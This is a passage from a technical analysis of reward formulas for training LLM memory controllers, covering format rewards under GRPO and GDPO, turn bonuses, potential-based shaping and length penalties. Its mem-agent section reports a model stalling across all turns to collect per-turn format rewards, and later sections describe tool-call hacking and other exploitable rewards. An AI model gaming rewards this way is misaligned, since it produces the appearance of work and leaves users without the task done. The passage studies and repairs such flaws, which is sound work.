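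A fourth variant gives invalid output a negative reward. In *HUOZIIME* (2026), a text-input system that extracts memories on the user's device, invalid JSON earns −1.0 and valid JSON earns at least 1.5. The minus sign makes no difference under GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward, so adding 1 to every reward (0 for invalid JSON and at least 2.5 for valid JSON) would train the model in the same way.

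### The same four attempts under each formula

The example below is illustrative, with invented scores. Suppose the controller makes four attempts to process a session, and the answer model then gets five questions:

- Attempt A makes only valid calls, and its notes support four right answers.
- Attempt B also makes only valid calls, but deletes useful entries and supports one right answer.
- Attempt C makes one good call, which supports three right answers, and one call that fails because it refers to a missing entry.
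- Attempt D produces text that the program can't parse, and supports none.

The table leaves out the length and content terms. The equal sum handles format as in Mem-α, and the strict gate works as in MemBuilder. With the small bonus, the ratio of task reward to format reward is 10 to 1, compared with 100 to 1 in MemHarness.

| Attempt | Task score | Valid share | Equal sum: reward | Advantage | Task + 0.1 × format: reward | Advantage | Strict gate: reward | Advantage |
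|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 | +1.19 | 0.90 | +1.28 | 0.8 | +1.68 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | +0.27 | 0.30 | −0.48 | 0.2 | −0.15 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | +0.12 | 0.65 | +0.55 | 0 | −0.76 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.58 | 0 | −1.35 | 0 | −0.76 |

All three formulas reinforce A and discourage D. They disagree about B and C.

Under the equal sum, B scores higher than C because its lead of 0.5 in validity outweighs C's lead of 0.4 on the task. D lowers the mean so far that both B and C are above it, so training reinforces B's harmful deletions, and does so more strongly than it reinforces C's useful note. With the small bonus, B's lead in validity adds only 0.05, so C scores higher than B, and B falls below the mean. Under the gate, C's reward is zero, and training discourages its useful call as strongly as D's unreadable text. B ranks above C again, but its advantage is negative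 because A's score raises the mean.

A moderate weight is enough to change one pattern into the other. If w is the weight on the format share, B's advantage becomes positive once w exceeds 0.53 and larger than C's once w exceeds 0.8. At the 100 to 1 ratio used in MemHarness, the advantages are +1.27, −0.62, +0.62 and −1.28, almost the same as with no format reward.

None of the formulas handles C properly, because all the calls in an attempt share a single advantage. The two sums reinforce both the good call and the failed one, and the gate discourages both.

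If all four attempts had been fully valid, the three formulas would have produced identical advantages. GRPO subtracts the mean, which cancels any format score shared by all attempts, and a gate that all attempts pass leaves the task scores unchanged. The choice of formula therefore matters mainly early in training, when much of the output is invalid, and later whenever the controller produces invalid output.

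### When the format weight has no effect

A weight of 0.1 suggests that format will always count for little. That is true only in groups whose attempts differ on the task. Suppose that every attempt has the same task score c, and that attempt i has format score fᵢ with weight w. Its reward is c + wfᵢ, and its advantage is

Aᵢ = (wfᵢ − w × mean of f) / (w × standard deviation of f) = (fᵢ − mean of f) / standard deviation of f

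When all attempts get the same task reward, the format weight scales both an attempt's difference from the mean reward and the standard deviation it is divided by, so the weight cancels. If all four attempts fail the task and their format scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0, a weight of 1 gives a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433. A weight of 0.1 gives 0.075 and 0.0433. With either weight, each valid attempt gets an advantage of +0.58 and the invalid one gets −1.73.

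The same weight has almost no effect when the task scores differ. If one of four attempts succeeds under the MemHarness reward, and the format scores are still 1, 1, 1 and 0 with the badly formatted attempt among the failures, the two well-formatted failures get −0.57 and the badly formatted one gets −0.59, a difference of about 0.02. When all four attempts fail, the difference between good and bad format is 2.31, about a hundred times as large.

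Groups in which every attempt fails are common early in training. After a short supervised warm-up, Wu and colleagues' model solved 7.6% of the household tasks without its memory. If training attempts succeeded at that rate on average, at least 53% of groups of eight would contain no success. In any of those groups where format scores differed, the format reward would have determined the entire update, despite having one-hundredth of the task reward's weight.

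In the exact-match run by He and colleagues, the task reward stayed at zero, so under the standard GRPO formula even the small format reward would have affected training as strongly as a full-sized one.

This can be useful early in training, when the model can't yet solve the task but can learn to write valid output, because the division strengthens the training signal for format. It is less desirable later in training, or when the format score includes a rule about behaviour, as in MemHarness, because the designer then has much less control over the rule's influence than the weight suggests.

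Omitting the division, as the MemAgent training did, preserves the weight. In the all-failure example, the advantages become +0.25 and −0.75 at a weight of 1, and +0.025 and −0.075 at a weight of 0.1. However, Liu and colleagues tried this on tool calling and got a poor result. Their figures for the 1.5-billion-parameter model are averages over five runs:

| Training method | Accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
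|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88 | 4.74 |
| GRPO | 30.18 | 76.33 |
| GRPO without the division | 29.26 | 0 |
| GDPO | 32.81 | 80.66 |

Without the division, accuracy improved nearly as much as with ordinary GRPO, but the model never learned the format. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of unstable training. The reward scales may also have contributed, since correctness ran from −3 to 3 in this experiment and format only from 0 to 1. Ordinary GRPO enlarges the format differences in groups where correctness is about equal, but without the division they stay small in every group.

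### Normalising each reward separately

The last row of the table is a method designed for this kind of problem, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO). It calculates a separate advantage for each reward within the group, then adds them:

Aᵢ = w_task × (advantage of i on the task) + w_format × (advantage of i on format)

A final step rescales these sums across the whole training batch. Because the weights multiply advantages instead of raw rewards, the division within each group can't cancel them. In the all-failure example, the task part is zero, and a format weight of 0.1 gives +0.058 and −0.173 before the final step, a tenth of what a weight of 1 would give. But if every group in the batch fails the task, the final step divides by a number proportional to the format weight, which cancels the weight.

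Applied to attempts A to D with equal weights, the method gives 2.17, 0.27, 0.33 and −2.77 before rescaling. C now scores slightly higher than B, whereas it scored lower under the equal sum. The format scores in this group are more spread out than the task scores, which gave them unintended extra influence on the equal sum. Dividing each set of scores by its own spread removes that influence. With a format weight of 0.1, the method gives 1.36, −0.54, 0.60 and −1.42, which is close to the result with the small bonus.

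Liu and colleagues developed GDPO mainly because adding rewards before computing advantages can hide differences between attempts. GRPO gives two attempts with total rewards of 0 and 1 the same advantages as two attempts with totals of 0 and 2, although an attempt with a total of 2 has satisfied both criteria. GDPO makes the advantages in the second case twice as large. Another of their examples is mistaken. In it, three attempts score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO's advantages are all zero. They state that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages, but with equal weights the two sets of advantages are opposites and cancel.

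In the tool-calling experiment, GDPO beat GRPO by 2.6 points on accuracy and 4.3 points on format with the smaller model. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 1.7 points on accuracy and 0.6 points on format. These gains are modest, but the experiment is the closest published test of format reward against task reward.

Results elsewhere are mixed. In *MemCalib*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained three models to give each retrieved memory the right amount of influence on a reply. Their nine reward components cover the possible combinations of intended and actual influence, rather than format and task. On their main 0–100 score, GDPO beat GRPO by 4.6 points with Qwen3-8B and by 1.1 points with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, but scored 0.2 points lower with Ministral-3-8B. Only the 4.6-point difference is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

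*InfoMem* (2026) trains an agent that keeps notes on long documents. One of its rewards is how much the notes raise the likelihood the model assigns to the correct answer. This increase is small for questions the model could already answer and large for hard ones, so adding it directly would let it dominate the reward on hard questions and have almost no effect on easy ones. The trainer therefore normalises it among the successful attempts in a group before adding it to the reward for a right answer.

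Normalising the format and task rewards separately can make a rare format error count as much as a wrong answer, before weighting. When every attempt has the same format score, the format advantage is zero, and *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that a small constant in the denominator keeps the calculation stable. But if one attempt in eight breaks the format, its format advantage is −2.65 and that of the others is +0.38, the same as the task advantages for one wrong answer in eight. A designer who regards the format error as trivial therefore needs a low format weight.

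Changing a reward's weight may not change how the model trades it against another reward. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, a reward for staying under 4,000 tokens was much easier to earn than one for correct answers. Lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a set of competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points, under either GRPO or GDPO. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased that share. Valid format is usually easier to learn than good memory, so a format weight may behave the same way.

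Making the easier reward conditional on the harder one worked better. When only correct answers could receive the length reward, GDPO's accuracy on the same problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. A memory controller's equivalent would be to give the format reward only when the answer is correct. This would reverse MemBuilder's gate, and it would not help a model that can't yet produce either the right format or the right answer.

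### Why a gate needs a model that already writes valid output

Suppose a controller produces its first valid output in a group of four attempts, and none of the four leads to a right answer. If the format and task rewards are added, the attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives the valid one an advantage of +1.73. With a gate, an attempt scores above zero only if it is valid and also earns some task reward, so all four score zero and the controller learns nothing from getting the format right.

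Once that happens, a gate reinforces valid formatting quite strongly. If the one valid attempt answers one of five questions correctly, the rewards are 0.2, 0, 0 and 0. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the valid attempt an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it had answered all five correctly.

The first successes are rarer when more outputs have to be valid at once. MemBuilder's controller produces four outputs for each session, one per type of memory, and the formula has a single gate for the whole attempt. If that gate requires all four outputs to be valid and each is valid 90% of the time, 66% of attempts pass. If each is valid half the time, 6% pass, and about 60% of groups of eight attempts contain no valid attempt.

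Shen and colleagues found that the untrained 4B model often wrote malformed JSON, left timestamps out of event records or used undefined operations. They therefore used supervised fine-tuning on 9,600 examples written by Claude 4.5 Sonnet before applying reinforcement learning. They also trained models with only one of the two stages. In the results below, Claude 4.5 Sonnet always answers the questions, and scores are percentages of correct answers. PerLTQA is a set of questions about fictional characters and their lives.

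| Training of the controller | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | PerLTQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.07 | 56.00 | 76.85 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 79.31 | 62.75 | 82.19 |
| Supervised only | 81.74 | 84.25 | 91.67 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 84.23 | 85.75 | 93.14 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that supervised training must come first for reinforcement learning to be effective. The LoCoMo column alone doesn't support such a strong claim, since reinforcement learning without supervised training gained 11.2 points there. The base model must have produced enough valid and useful output to pass the gate and earn some reward. The other two columns support the claim better. On LongMemEval, reinforcement learning alone gained 6.8 points and supervised training alone gained 28.3, even though the training dialogues for both came from that benchmark.

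The comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to format, because the examples from Claude 4.5 Sonnet demonstrate which facts to keep and how to word them as well as valid JSON. After supervised training, the small model scored within a point of the 82.61 that Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached on LoCoMo when managing the memory itself, so it had clearly learned more than JSON syntax. A warm-up on examples with valid syntax but unremarkable content would separate the effect of format from that of content.

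Reinforcement learning after the warm-up added 2.5 points on LoCoMo and 1.5 on each of the other two benchmarks. On LongMemEval, 1.5 points is six questions, since each of its 500 questions has its own dialogue and setting aside the 100 training dialogues leaves 400. All three benchmarks improved, which makes the gain more credible than a single difference would be.

In *LazyMem*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) take more precautions with their gate. Their system stores messages unchanged, and a 4B model selects and shortens the relevant ones when a question arrives. Output is valid only if it is a single JSON array with exactly one decision per message and a shortened text for each message it keeps. The model first learns the format from a teacher's examples, and a KL penalty during reinforcement learning helps preserve it. At first, the gate multiplies only a reward for keeping and dropping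 the right messages, which takes little compute. A judge model starts scoring the shortened texts once the share of valid output on a validation set passes a threshold, because before then many of its calls would be wasted on text that the program can't parse.

A warm-up can lower task performance. Wu and colleagues' warm-up used 200 example episodes and 200 examples of summarising episodes into memories, mainly to teach the required format. Success on the shopping tasks rose from 7.8% to 17.6%, but on the household tasks it fell from 14.5% to 7.6%. Reinforcement learning later reversed this drop, raising household success to 85.2%.

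### Choosing between the three

The main experiments in these papers do not compare all three formulas by training the same controller with each. The arguments for each formula are based on the arithmetic above and on how well the formula suits a particular model.

Adding the format and task rewards with equal weight suits a small model that often makes format errors and has no teacher to imitate. The model is rewarded for valid output before it has any success on the task, and a format score based on the share of valid calls also credits partial improvement. Mem-α shows that a 4B model can learn to manage three types of memory this way without a supervised warm-up. The risk is that the sum also rewards attempts like B, which makes valid calls that damage the memory. A designer can estimate this risk in advance by comparing typical differences in format score, multiplied by the weight, with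 typical differences in task score.

A small format bonus makes more sense after a warm-up, when format errors are occasional and the task reward already distinguishes good attempts from bad ones. The bonus then discourages errors without changing the ranking of attempts that clearly differ on the task. If the weight is also meant to apply in groups where every attempt earns the same task reward, the trainer should normalise the two rewards separately and weight the resulting advantages, rather than just choose a smaller weight.

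The argument for a gate is strongest when partly valid output is useless, for instance when the program rejects a whole batch of operations if one is broken. A gate never rewards valid format alone, and it lets the trainer skip the judge for output that fails the check. It can also be combined with separate normalisation. In *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which trains models to assess the safety of AI agents, a response without a proper analysis earns zero on all three rewards, and GDPO then normalises each reward separately. A strict gate discards useful evidence when the program can carry out the valid calls and ignore the rest, as with attempt C. This loss grows with the number of calls. If each call is valid 95% of the time, a set of ten passes the gate only about 60% of the time.

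## When format reward can be earned without doing the task

The formulas compared so far cap the format reward at one full score per attempt, however many turns the attempt takes. A trainer can instead give a format reward on every turn, so that the rewards add up. In one documented case, a memory agent learned to keep collecting these rewards until it ran out of turns.

### The mem-agent case

In *mem-agent*, Tekparmak and Kaya (2025) describe training a small model at the company Dria to manage a memory made of markdown files. A file called user.md holds facts about the user and links to separate files about people and organisations. The agent writes Python code to create, read, update and delete files, list folders and follow links. In an example from Dria's September 2025 announcement, also titled *mem-agent*, the user asks for the exact job title in his contract. The agent finds no title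 in user.md or the file about his employer, so it asks him for it. When he answers "AI Researcher", it adds a line to user.md.

Every turn had to contain a block of reasoning and a block of code, and the agent ended the task by adding a reply. A judge model scored the result. The format reward depended only on whether the two blocks existed. Tekparmak and Kaya had seen conflicting opinions on format rewards and kept theirs because the reward curves looked better with it. That is weak evidence if the curves included the format reward, because they would then rise as the formatting improved even if the agent made no progress on the task.

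In early runs with Qwen3 models, training degraded after about 20 steps, and the models then produced incoherent text and earned no reward. Higher rewards were associated with longer reasoning, so Tekparmak and Kaya set a minimum length for the reasoning block. This didn't help, and neither did changing the training algorithm, learning rates, clipping or KL penalty. After they switched to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Dr. GRPO, the training and validation rewards, which had diverged, moved together again.

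They found the problem by reading sample attempts from each training step. The model was keeping to the format for all 8 available turns, because this earned more reward than solving the task sooner, for instance on the fifth turn. Comparing the training and validation curves could not have exposed this, because the validation score was also a reward, computed on held-out examples, and stalling could raise both.

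### Why stalling paid

Suppose, for illustration, that each well-formed turn earns b = 0.5, solving the task earns S = 1, and the limit is T = 8 turns. An attempt that solves the task on turn k earns kb + S, and one that uses every turn without solving it earns Tb. Solving the task on turn 5 therefore earns 2.5 + 1 = 3.5, while stalling for 8 turns earns 4. The table also covers two larger success rewards.

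| Outcome | S = 1 | S = 2 | S = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved on turn 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Solved on turn 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Solved on turn 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Solved on turn 8 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Never solved, 8 turns used | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Doubling the success reward to 2 makes solving on turn 5 worth more than stalling, but solving on turn 3 still earns only 3.5, less than the 4 earned by stalling. Solving on turn k beats stalling only if S is greater than (T − k)b, so S must exceed 3.5 for every solution to beat stalling. Even then, the agent has an incentive to delay, because a solution on turn 8 earns 3.5 more than the same solution on turn 1, whatever the value of S.

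These totals also assume that the agent always answers correctly when it tries. If it replies on turn 5 and is right with probability p, its expected reward with S = 2 is 2.5 + 2p. This exceeds 4 only when p is above 0.75, so on harder questions stalling still has the higher expected reward.

Training can reinforce stalling before the model has solved anything. Suppose four attempts all fail, after 2, 3, 5 and 8 turns. Their rewards are 1, 1.5, 2.5 and 4, with a mean of 2.25. Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantages are −1.25, −0.75, +0.25 and +1.75, and the longest failure is reinforced most strongly. Once every attempt in a group stalls for 8 turns, they all receive 4 and the advantages are zero, so the group does not push the model back towards the task.

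### What the repairs changed

Tekparmak and Kaya first added a penalty for reaching the turn limit. Before this, the model began to degrade and collapse after only 12 training steps. With the penalty, scores kept rising well past step 20.

In the invented example with S = 1, a penalty of 1 lowers the value of stalling from 4 to 3, below the 3.5 for solving on turn 5. But an agent that gives a wrong reply on turn 7 avoids the penalty and also earns 3.5. A penalty at the turn limit therefore removes the highest-reward form of stalling but leaves a slightly shorter one.

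They later replaced the constant turn reward with one that fell each turn until half the allowed turns had passed, then became increasingly negative. They also doubled the success reward and stopped rewarding the reasoning blocks. They then tabulated the total reward for every scenario they could think of and adjusted the values until solving the task in few turns earned more than collecting format rewards.

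The next table does this for an invented schedule of +0.4, +0.3, +0.2, +0.1, −0.1, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.4, with a success reward of 2. The flat columns use the original values of 0.5 and 1.

| Attempt ends on turn | Flat: solved | Flat: not solved | Falling: solved | Falling: not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
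| 8 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Under the falling schedule, the worst solved attempt earns 2.0 and the best unsolved one earns 1.0, so an agent never gains by failing. It still has some incentive to delay, because a solution on turn 4 earns 0.6 more than one on turn 1. This may be harmless for an agent that should read a file before editing it. To get the fewest possible turns, a designer would have to penalise every turn after the first, or reduce the success reward on each turn by more than the turn bonus adds.

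The bonus for checking for user.md or reading it on the first turn did not cause this problem. Tekparmak and Kaya report that it worked very well in teaching the agent to look before acting. The agent can earn this bonus only once, so taking extra turns doesn't increase it.

Tekparmak and Kaya also had to change the task reward for memory updates. The judge had originally compared the agent's code with a target list of changes, and training had not improved performance on these tasks. They instead gave the judge the correct answer and the contents of the memory folder before and after the attempt. The reward therefore depends on the state of the memory, whereas a judge that reads only code may approve an edit that fails when run.

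The final model, based on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, scored 75% on the team's own 56-question benchmark, against 39% for the untrained version. On the 11 update questions, the score rose from 0% to 73%. These gains can't be attributed to the reward repairs alone, because Tekparmak and Kaya also changed the base model, the training algorithm, the data, the learning rates and the batch size. Batch size evidently mattered, since one run with the repaired rewards improved until about step 15, while a repeat with a larger batch was still stable after 120 steps.

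This evidence comes from one team's training log. The turn-limit penalty has the clearest before-and-after comparison, but the team reports no repeated runs, so we can't tell how much the collapse point varies by chance. The stalling is better established, because the team saw it in the attempts and the rewards explain it. It is less clear why the stalling ended in collapse. Identical rewards within groups would explain why learning stopped, but not why the model became incoherent.

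### Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A table of scenarios can miss the one the model finds. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes potential-based reward shaping, a way of adding rewards that never changes which policy is best.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrate the problem with a bicycle. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so going forward and back gives a net reward of 1. By repeating this, the rider can eventually collect more than the reward for reaching the goal. Klassen also cites a 1998 bicycle experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, in which a learning agent with a reward of this kind drove in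 circles around its starting point.

The solution is to charge for moving away. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure progress towards the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns the added reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. In the bicycle example, a move forward now gains 3 and a move back loses 3. Going forward and back therefore costs 2, just as it did without the added reward.

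Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, note that nearly all LLM training sets γ to 1. The added rewards over a whole attempt are then

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})) = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero whenever an attempt ends, the total is −Φ(s₀). Every attempt from the same starting point gets that same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

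A flat turn bonus fails this test because its total is 0.5 times the number of turns, which the agent controls. It would pass if the potential were defined as 0.5 times the number of well-formed turns so far and returned to zero on the last turn. An attempt that ends on turn 5 would then earn 0.5 on each of the first four turns and lose 2 on the last. One that ends on turn 8 would earn 3.5 and then lose 3.5, so the total would be zero in both cases. The mem-agent bonus had no such final deduction, so the agent kept the full bonus.

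The final deduction also has to apply when an attempt runs out of turns. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) leaves the potential in place at the time limit in its simulated navigation tasks. This makes little difference there, because with γ at 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, discounting shrinks the leftover to about 4% of the potential. With γ at 1 and a limit of 8 turns, there is no discounting, so a stalling agent would keep the full potential of 4.

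In their experiments, an agent rewarded for getting closer to the goal, with no penalty for moving away, never learned the task in 20 runs. Going back and forth between two neighbouring squares earned about 2.0 in discounted reward, roughly as much as reaching the goal. On a map with lava, a potential based on the shortest path sped up learning, while one based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit and more than doubled deaths in the lava early in training. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy, but it doesn't ensure that training finds that policy quickly or safely.

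When a memory controller is trained with ordinary GRPO, all the attempts in a group start from the same input, so they have the same shaping total, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean. Shaping therefore can't distort training or improve it. It can help only if the trainer scores individual turns, as *PGPO* (2026) does by estimating potentials from groups of attempts and using the differences between successive states.

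A potential for memory might assign 0.2 to each needed fact in the memory bank. Adding such a fact would earn 0.2 and deleting it would lose 0.2, so a controller could not gain reward by repeatedly adding and deleting the same fact. If only additions were rewarded, each repetition would earn another 0.2. The trainer has to know which facts are needed, which is possible with synthetic data but rarely in real use. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about web navigation, where the true potentials are unknown and practical methods often give up the guarantee for a more useful training signal.

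### Similar openings in other format rewards

The weaknesses described next for Mem-α, SEARL and MemHarness follow from their reward formulas, but no one has reported seeing them in the systems' behaviour.

Mem-α rewards the share of calls that run without error, so a controller can get the full format score by making one trivial call. Suppose a text has 20 chunks, with one question about each. For one chunk, the controller makes ten useful calls, one of which fails, and scores 0.9 for format. If it had only stored one short fact, it would have scored 1.0. Losing the answer to that chunk's question would lower the task score by only 0.05, so the total reward would be 0.05 higher. The length and content terms do little to prevent this, because the length term favours a smaller memory and the content term is also a share, so one acceptable entry can get the full score.

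This incentive weakens as the controller becomes more reliable. If 99% of its calls are valid, a single call gains only about 0.01 on average, less than the reward lost by missing the answer. A lower format weight also weakens the incentive. *Learning to Remember* (2026) rewards a similar share of valid calls with a weight of 0.5, which would make the gain and the loss in this example equal. Rewarding the number of valid calls instead of the share would encourage the controller to add unnecessary memory entries.

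*SEARL* (2026), which trains agents to build up a memory of tools, is closer to the mem-agent case. It gives a format reward for every step with well-formed output, and further rewards for a plan that the program can parse and for a new tool that meets the registration format. If the trainer adds these rewards up over an attempt, an agent can earn more by taking extra steps. The agent can also be rewarded for creating a tool that isn't useful.

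MemHarness rewards the agent for making one to five retrievals per episode. A single useless retrieval meets this requirement, because the agent can reject the result and rely on its own reasoning. The criterion adds at most 0.033 to the reward, but it determines the whole update when all the attempts in a group succeed and differ only in whether they retrieve. Training then discourages attempts that make no retrieval, even if the agent was right not to consult its memory. If every task were equally hard, about 28% of groups of eight would consist entirely of successes at the trained agent's 85% success rate on household tasks.

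The reported behaviour doesn't show whether this happens. Wu and colleagues found that retrievals on the household tasks fell to two or three per attempt during training. A single retrieval would have earned the bonus, so the format reward alone doesn't explain the extra ones. On the shopping tasks, the trained agent rejected 56% of the memories it retrieved, which could reflect careful filtering or needless searching. The results with memory switched off at test time are more informative. Success fell from 85.2% to 83.0% on the household tasks and from 75.6% to 73.6% on the shopping tasks, so the retrievals helped only a little.

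*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied research agents, which search the web and other sources to answer questions. Agents trained on format and answer rewards came to rely on a narrow set of tools and made searches that had no effect on their reasoning, which the paper calls tool-call hacking. Its remedy requires the agent to cite the evidence it uses, then alters that evidence to test whether the agent's judgement of its usefulness changes. *DeltaMem* has a simpler safeguard for memory updates. Its retrieval reward depends on finding the existing entries that the update concerns, so an arbitrary search would not earn it.

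A cap is another way to limit such rewards. In *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025), an agent earns 0.1 for each turn with a valid tool call, up to a maximum of 1, plus 1 for success or −1 for failure. Apart from a small format bonus, a failed attempt can therefore earn at most 0, less than any success. But a success with ten tool-call turns earns 2.0, while one with three earns 1.3, so the reward still encourages unnecessary calls until the agent reaches the cap.

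*OpenReward* (2025), which trains a model to judge long answers with the help of search tools, rewards tool use only when the final judgement is correct. The model searched too much when tool use was rewarded regardless of correctness, and too little when only the judgement was rewarded. In the invented mem-agent example, the same condition would reduce the reward for stalling to zero, but solving on turn 8 would still earn twice as much as solving on turn 3. The turn bonus would therefore also need a cap or a falling schedule.

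*MUA-RL* (2025) avoids these problems by dropping the format reward. Its agents earn a reward of 1 for completing the whole task and 0 otherwise, so they gain nothing from extra turns or valid syntax alone. Like a gate, this approach is a poor fit for a small controller that still writes mostly invalid calls.

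## Rewarding short memories without losing facts

Rewarding a controller only for right answers gives it little incentive to leave anything out. Omitting a fact loses the reward for any question that depends on it. Storing a fact that nobody asks about usually doesn't reduce the reward, because the answer model reads only the entries that the search returns. Extra entries do harm only when they push useful ones out of the search results or confuse the answer model. Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026), who trained a memory controller at Tencent, warn in *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* that rewarding recall alone encourages storing everything. Many designers therefore add a length term, though the survey *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) lists adding costs to the reward as an open problem.

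### How much a trained controller stores

For Mem-α, Wang and colleagues report the size, in thousands of tokens, of the final memory on each validation dataset. They also report the size for a long-context baseline, which keeps the whole text.

| Dataset | Questions per text | Whole text | Untrained controller | Trained controller | Trained as share of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 97 | 10.6 | 3.3 | 10.1 | 95% |
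| HotpotQA | 17 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 8.7 | 90% |
| PerLTQA | 100 | 13.1 | 9.0 | 11.2 | 85% |
| TREC-C | 100 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 103% |
| NLU | 100 | 6.1 | 2.9 | 6.5 | 107% |
| PubMed | 100 | 16.7 | 4.4 | 12.3 | 74% |
| BookSum | 1 | 15.4 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 14% |

On SQuAD, whose questions cover details in short passages, training tripled the size of the memory and raised the score from 0.338 to 0.786. Judging by the memory's size, the trained controller seems to have learned to store the passages almost word for word, but the entries could also be long paraphrases. Some of the growth may come from fewer invalid calls. The length reward does not explain the growth, since a controller trained without one stored 9.7K tokens on SQuAD.

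The BookSum task is to summarise a book chapter, and the summary is scored by the keywords it contains. The trained controller kept 2.2K of 15.4K tokens and scored 0.187, against 0.052 for the baseline that kept everything. A summary needs only the main points, so dropping detail does little harm. The number of questions can't fully explain why the controller kept so little, because it kept 90% of the text on HotpotQA, which had only 17 questions. It could not predict which facts those questions would be about. The BookSum input also includes an instruction to keep a summary, which may account for part of the difference.

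Wang and colleagues report a saving of about 50% over the baselines. Across these seven datasets, the average memory was 7.9K tokens, 27% shorter than the whole text at 10.8K.

### Raising the weight on short memory

Wang and colleagues trained controllers with four values of β, the weight on Mem-α's reward for keeping the memory short relative to the source. They kept γ, the weight on the judge-based content reward, at 0.1. The published averages at the three lower values of β don't match the individual scores, so the table also gives the plain mean of the seven dataset scores.

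| β | Published average | Mean of the seven scores | NLU score | NLU memory | SQuAD memory | BookSum memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.630 | 0.620 | 0.629 | 5.4K | 9.7K | 4.5K |
| 0.05 | 0.642 | 0.619 | 0.658 | 6.5K | 10.1K | 2.2K |
| 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.515 | 0.176 | 0.8K | 9.8K | 3.0K |
| 0.4 | 0.509 | 0.510 | 0.405 | 1.4K | 8.8K | 1.5K |

A length-reward weight of 0.05 halved memory size on BookSum and changed it little elsewhere. The published average is slightly higher with this weight than with no length reward, but the advantage disappears in the recalculated means. Weights of 0.2 and 0.4 clearly lowered the average.

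SQuAD memory stayed large at every weight β because a correct answer adds more to the reward than leaving out a short passage. Each of the 97 questions adds 0.0103 to the reward if answered correctly. With β at 0.05, leaving out a 100-token passage from a 10,600-token text adds 0.0005, so the passage is worth keeping if it raises the chance of answering one question by about 5 percentage points. Even with β at 0.4, it needs to raise that chance by only 37 points, and the text has nearly one question for every 100 tokens.

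The damage was concentrated in three datasets where the controller reads labelled sentences and the answer model must then label new ones. On NLU, the score fell from 0.658 to 0.176 as β rose from 0.05 to 0.2 and the memory shrank from 6.5K to 0.8K tokens. The added reward for a shorter memory did not make up for this drop in score. The next table compares the controllers trained at the two weights, using β = 0.2 to weight the saved length.

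| Dataset | Labels | Score lost | Length reward gained | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-C | 6 | 0.108 | 0.185 | +0.077 |
| PubMed | 5 | 0.144 | 0.143 | about 0 |
| NLU | 68 | 0.482 | 0.187 | −0.295 |

Discarding the examples improved performance on TREC-C, made little difference on PubMed and greatly reduced performance on NLU. A few written rules can describe TREC-C's six categories but can hardly describe NLU's 68. The same model handles all three datasets, and their inputs look alike, so it may have learned to discard examples from the datasets with few labels and then done the same on NLU.

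Results on longer, held-out texts fit this explanation. On TREC-C, the score rose from 0.71 to 0.81 as memory shrank from 120K to 3K tokens. On BANKING77, which has 77 labels, the score fell from 0.70 to 0.02 as memory shrank from 133K to 5K.

Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, and some of the results look erratic. NLU did better with β at 0.4 than at 0.2. On summaries of whole novels, raising β from 0.05 to 0.2 increased the memory from 19K to 118K tokens, even though the reward favours shorter memories. The ablation still gives good reason to be wary of large weights, but it can't establish a safe limit between 0.05 and 0.2.

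Shortening a memory seems to hurt performance mainly when it removes information the task requires. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) tested this by cutting stored text to its last few tokens, regardless of content. At full length, relevant memories raised an agent's reward by 0.34. As the text was shortened in three steps to the length of a summary, the gain fell to 0.31, 0.19 and 0.08, while the share of memories that still held the required information fell from 100% to 84%, 48% and 29%. The cuts changed length and content together, so the results don't prove that the missing information caused the loss.

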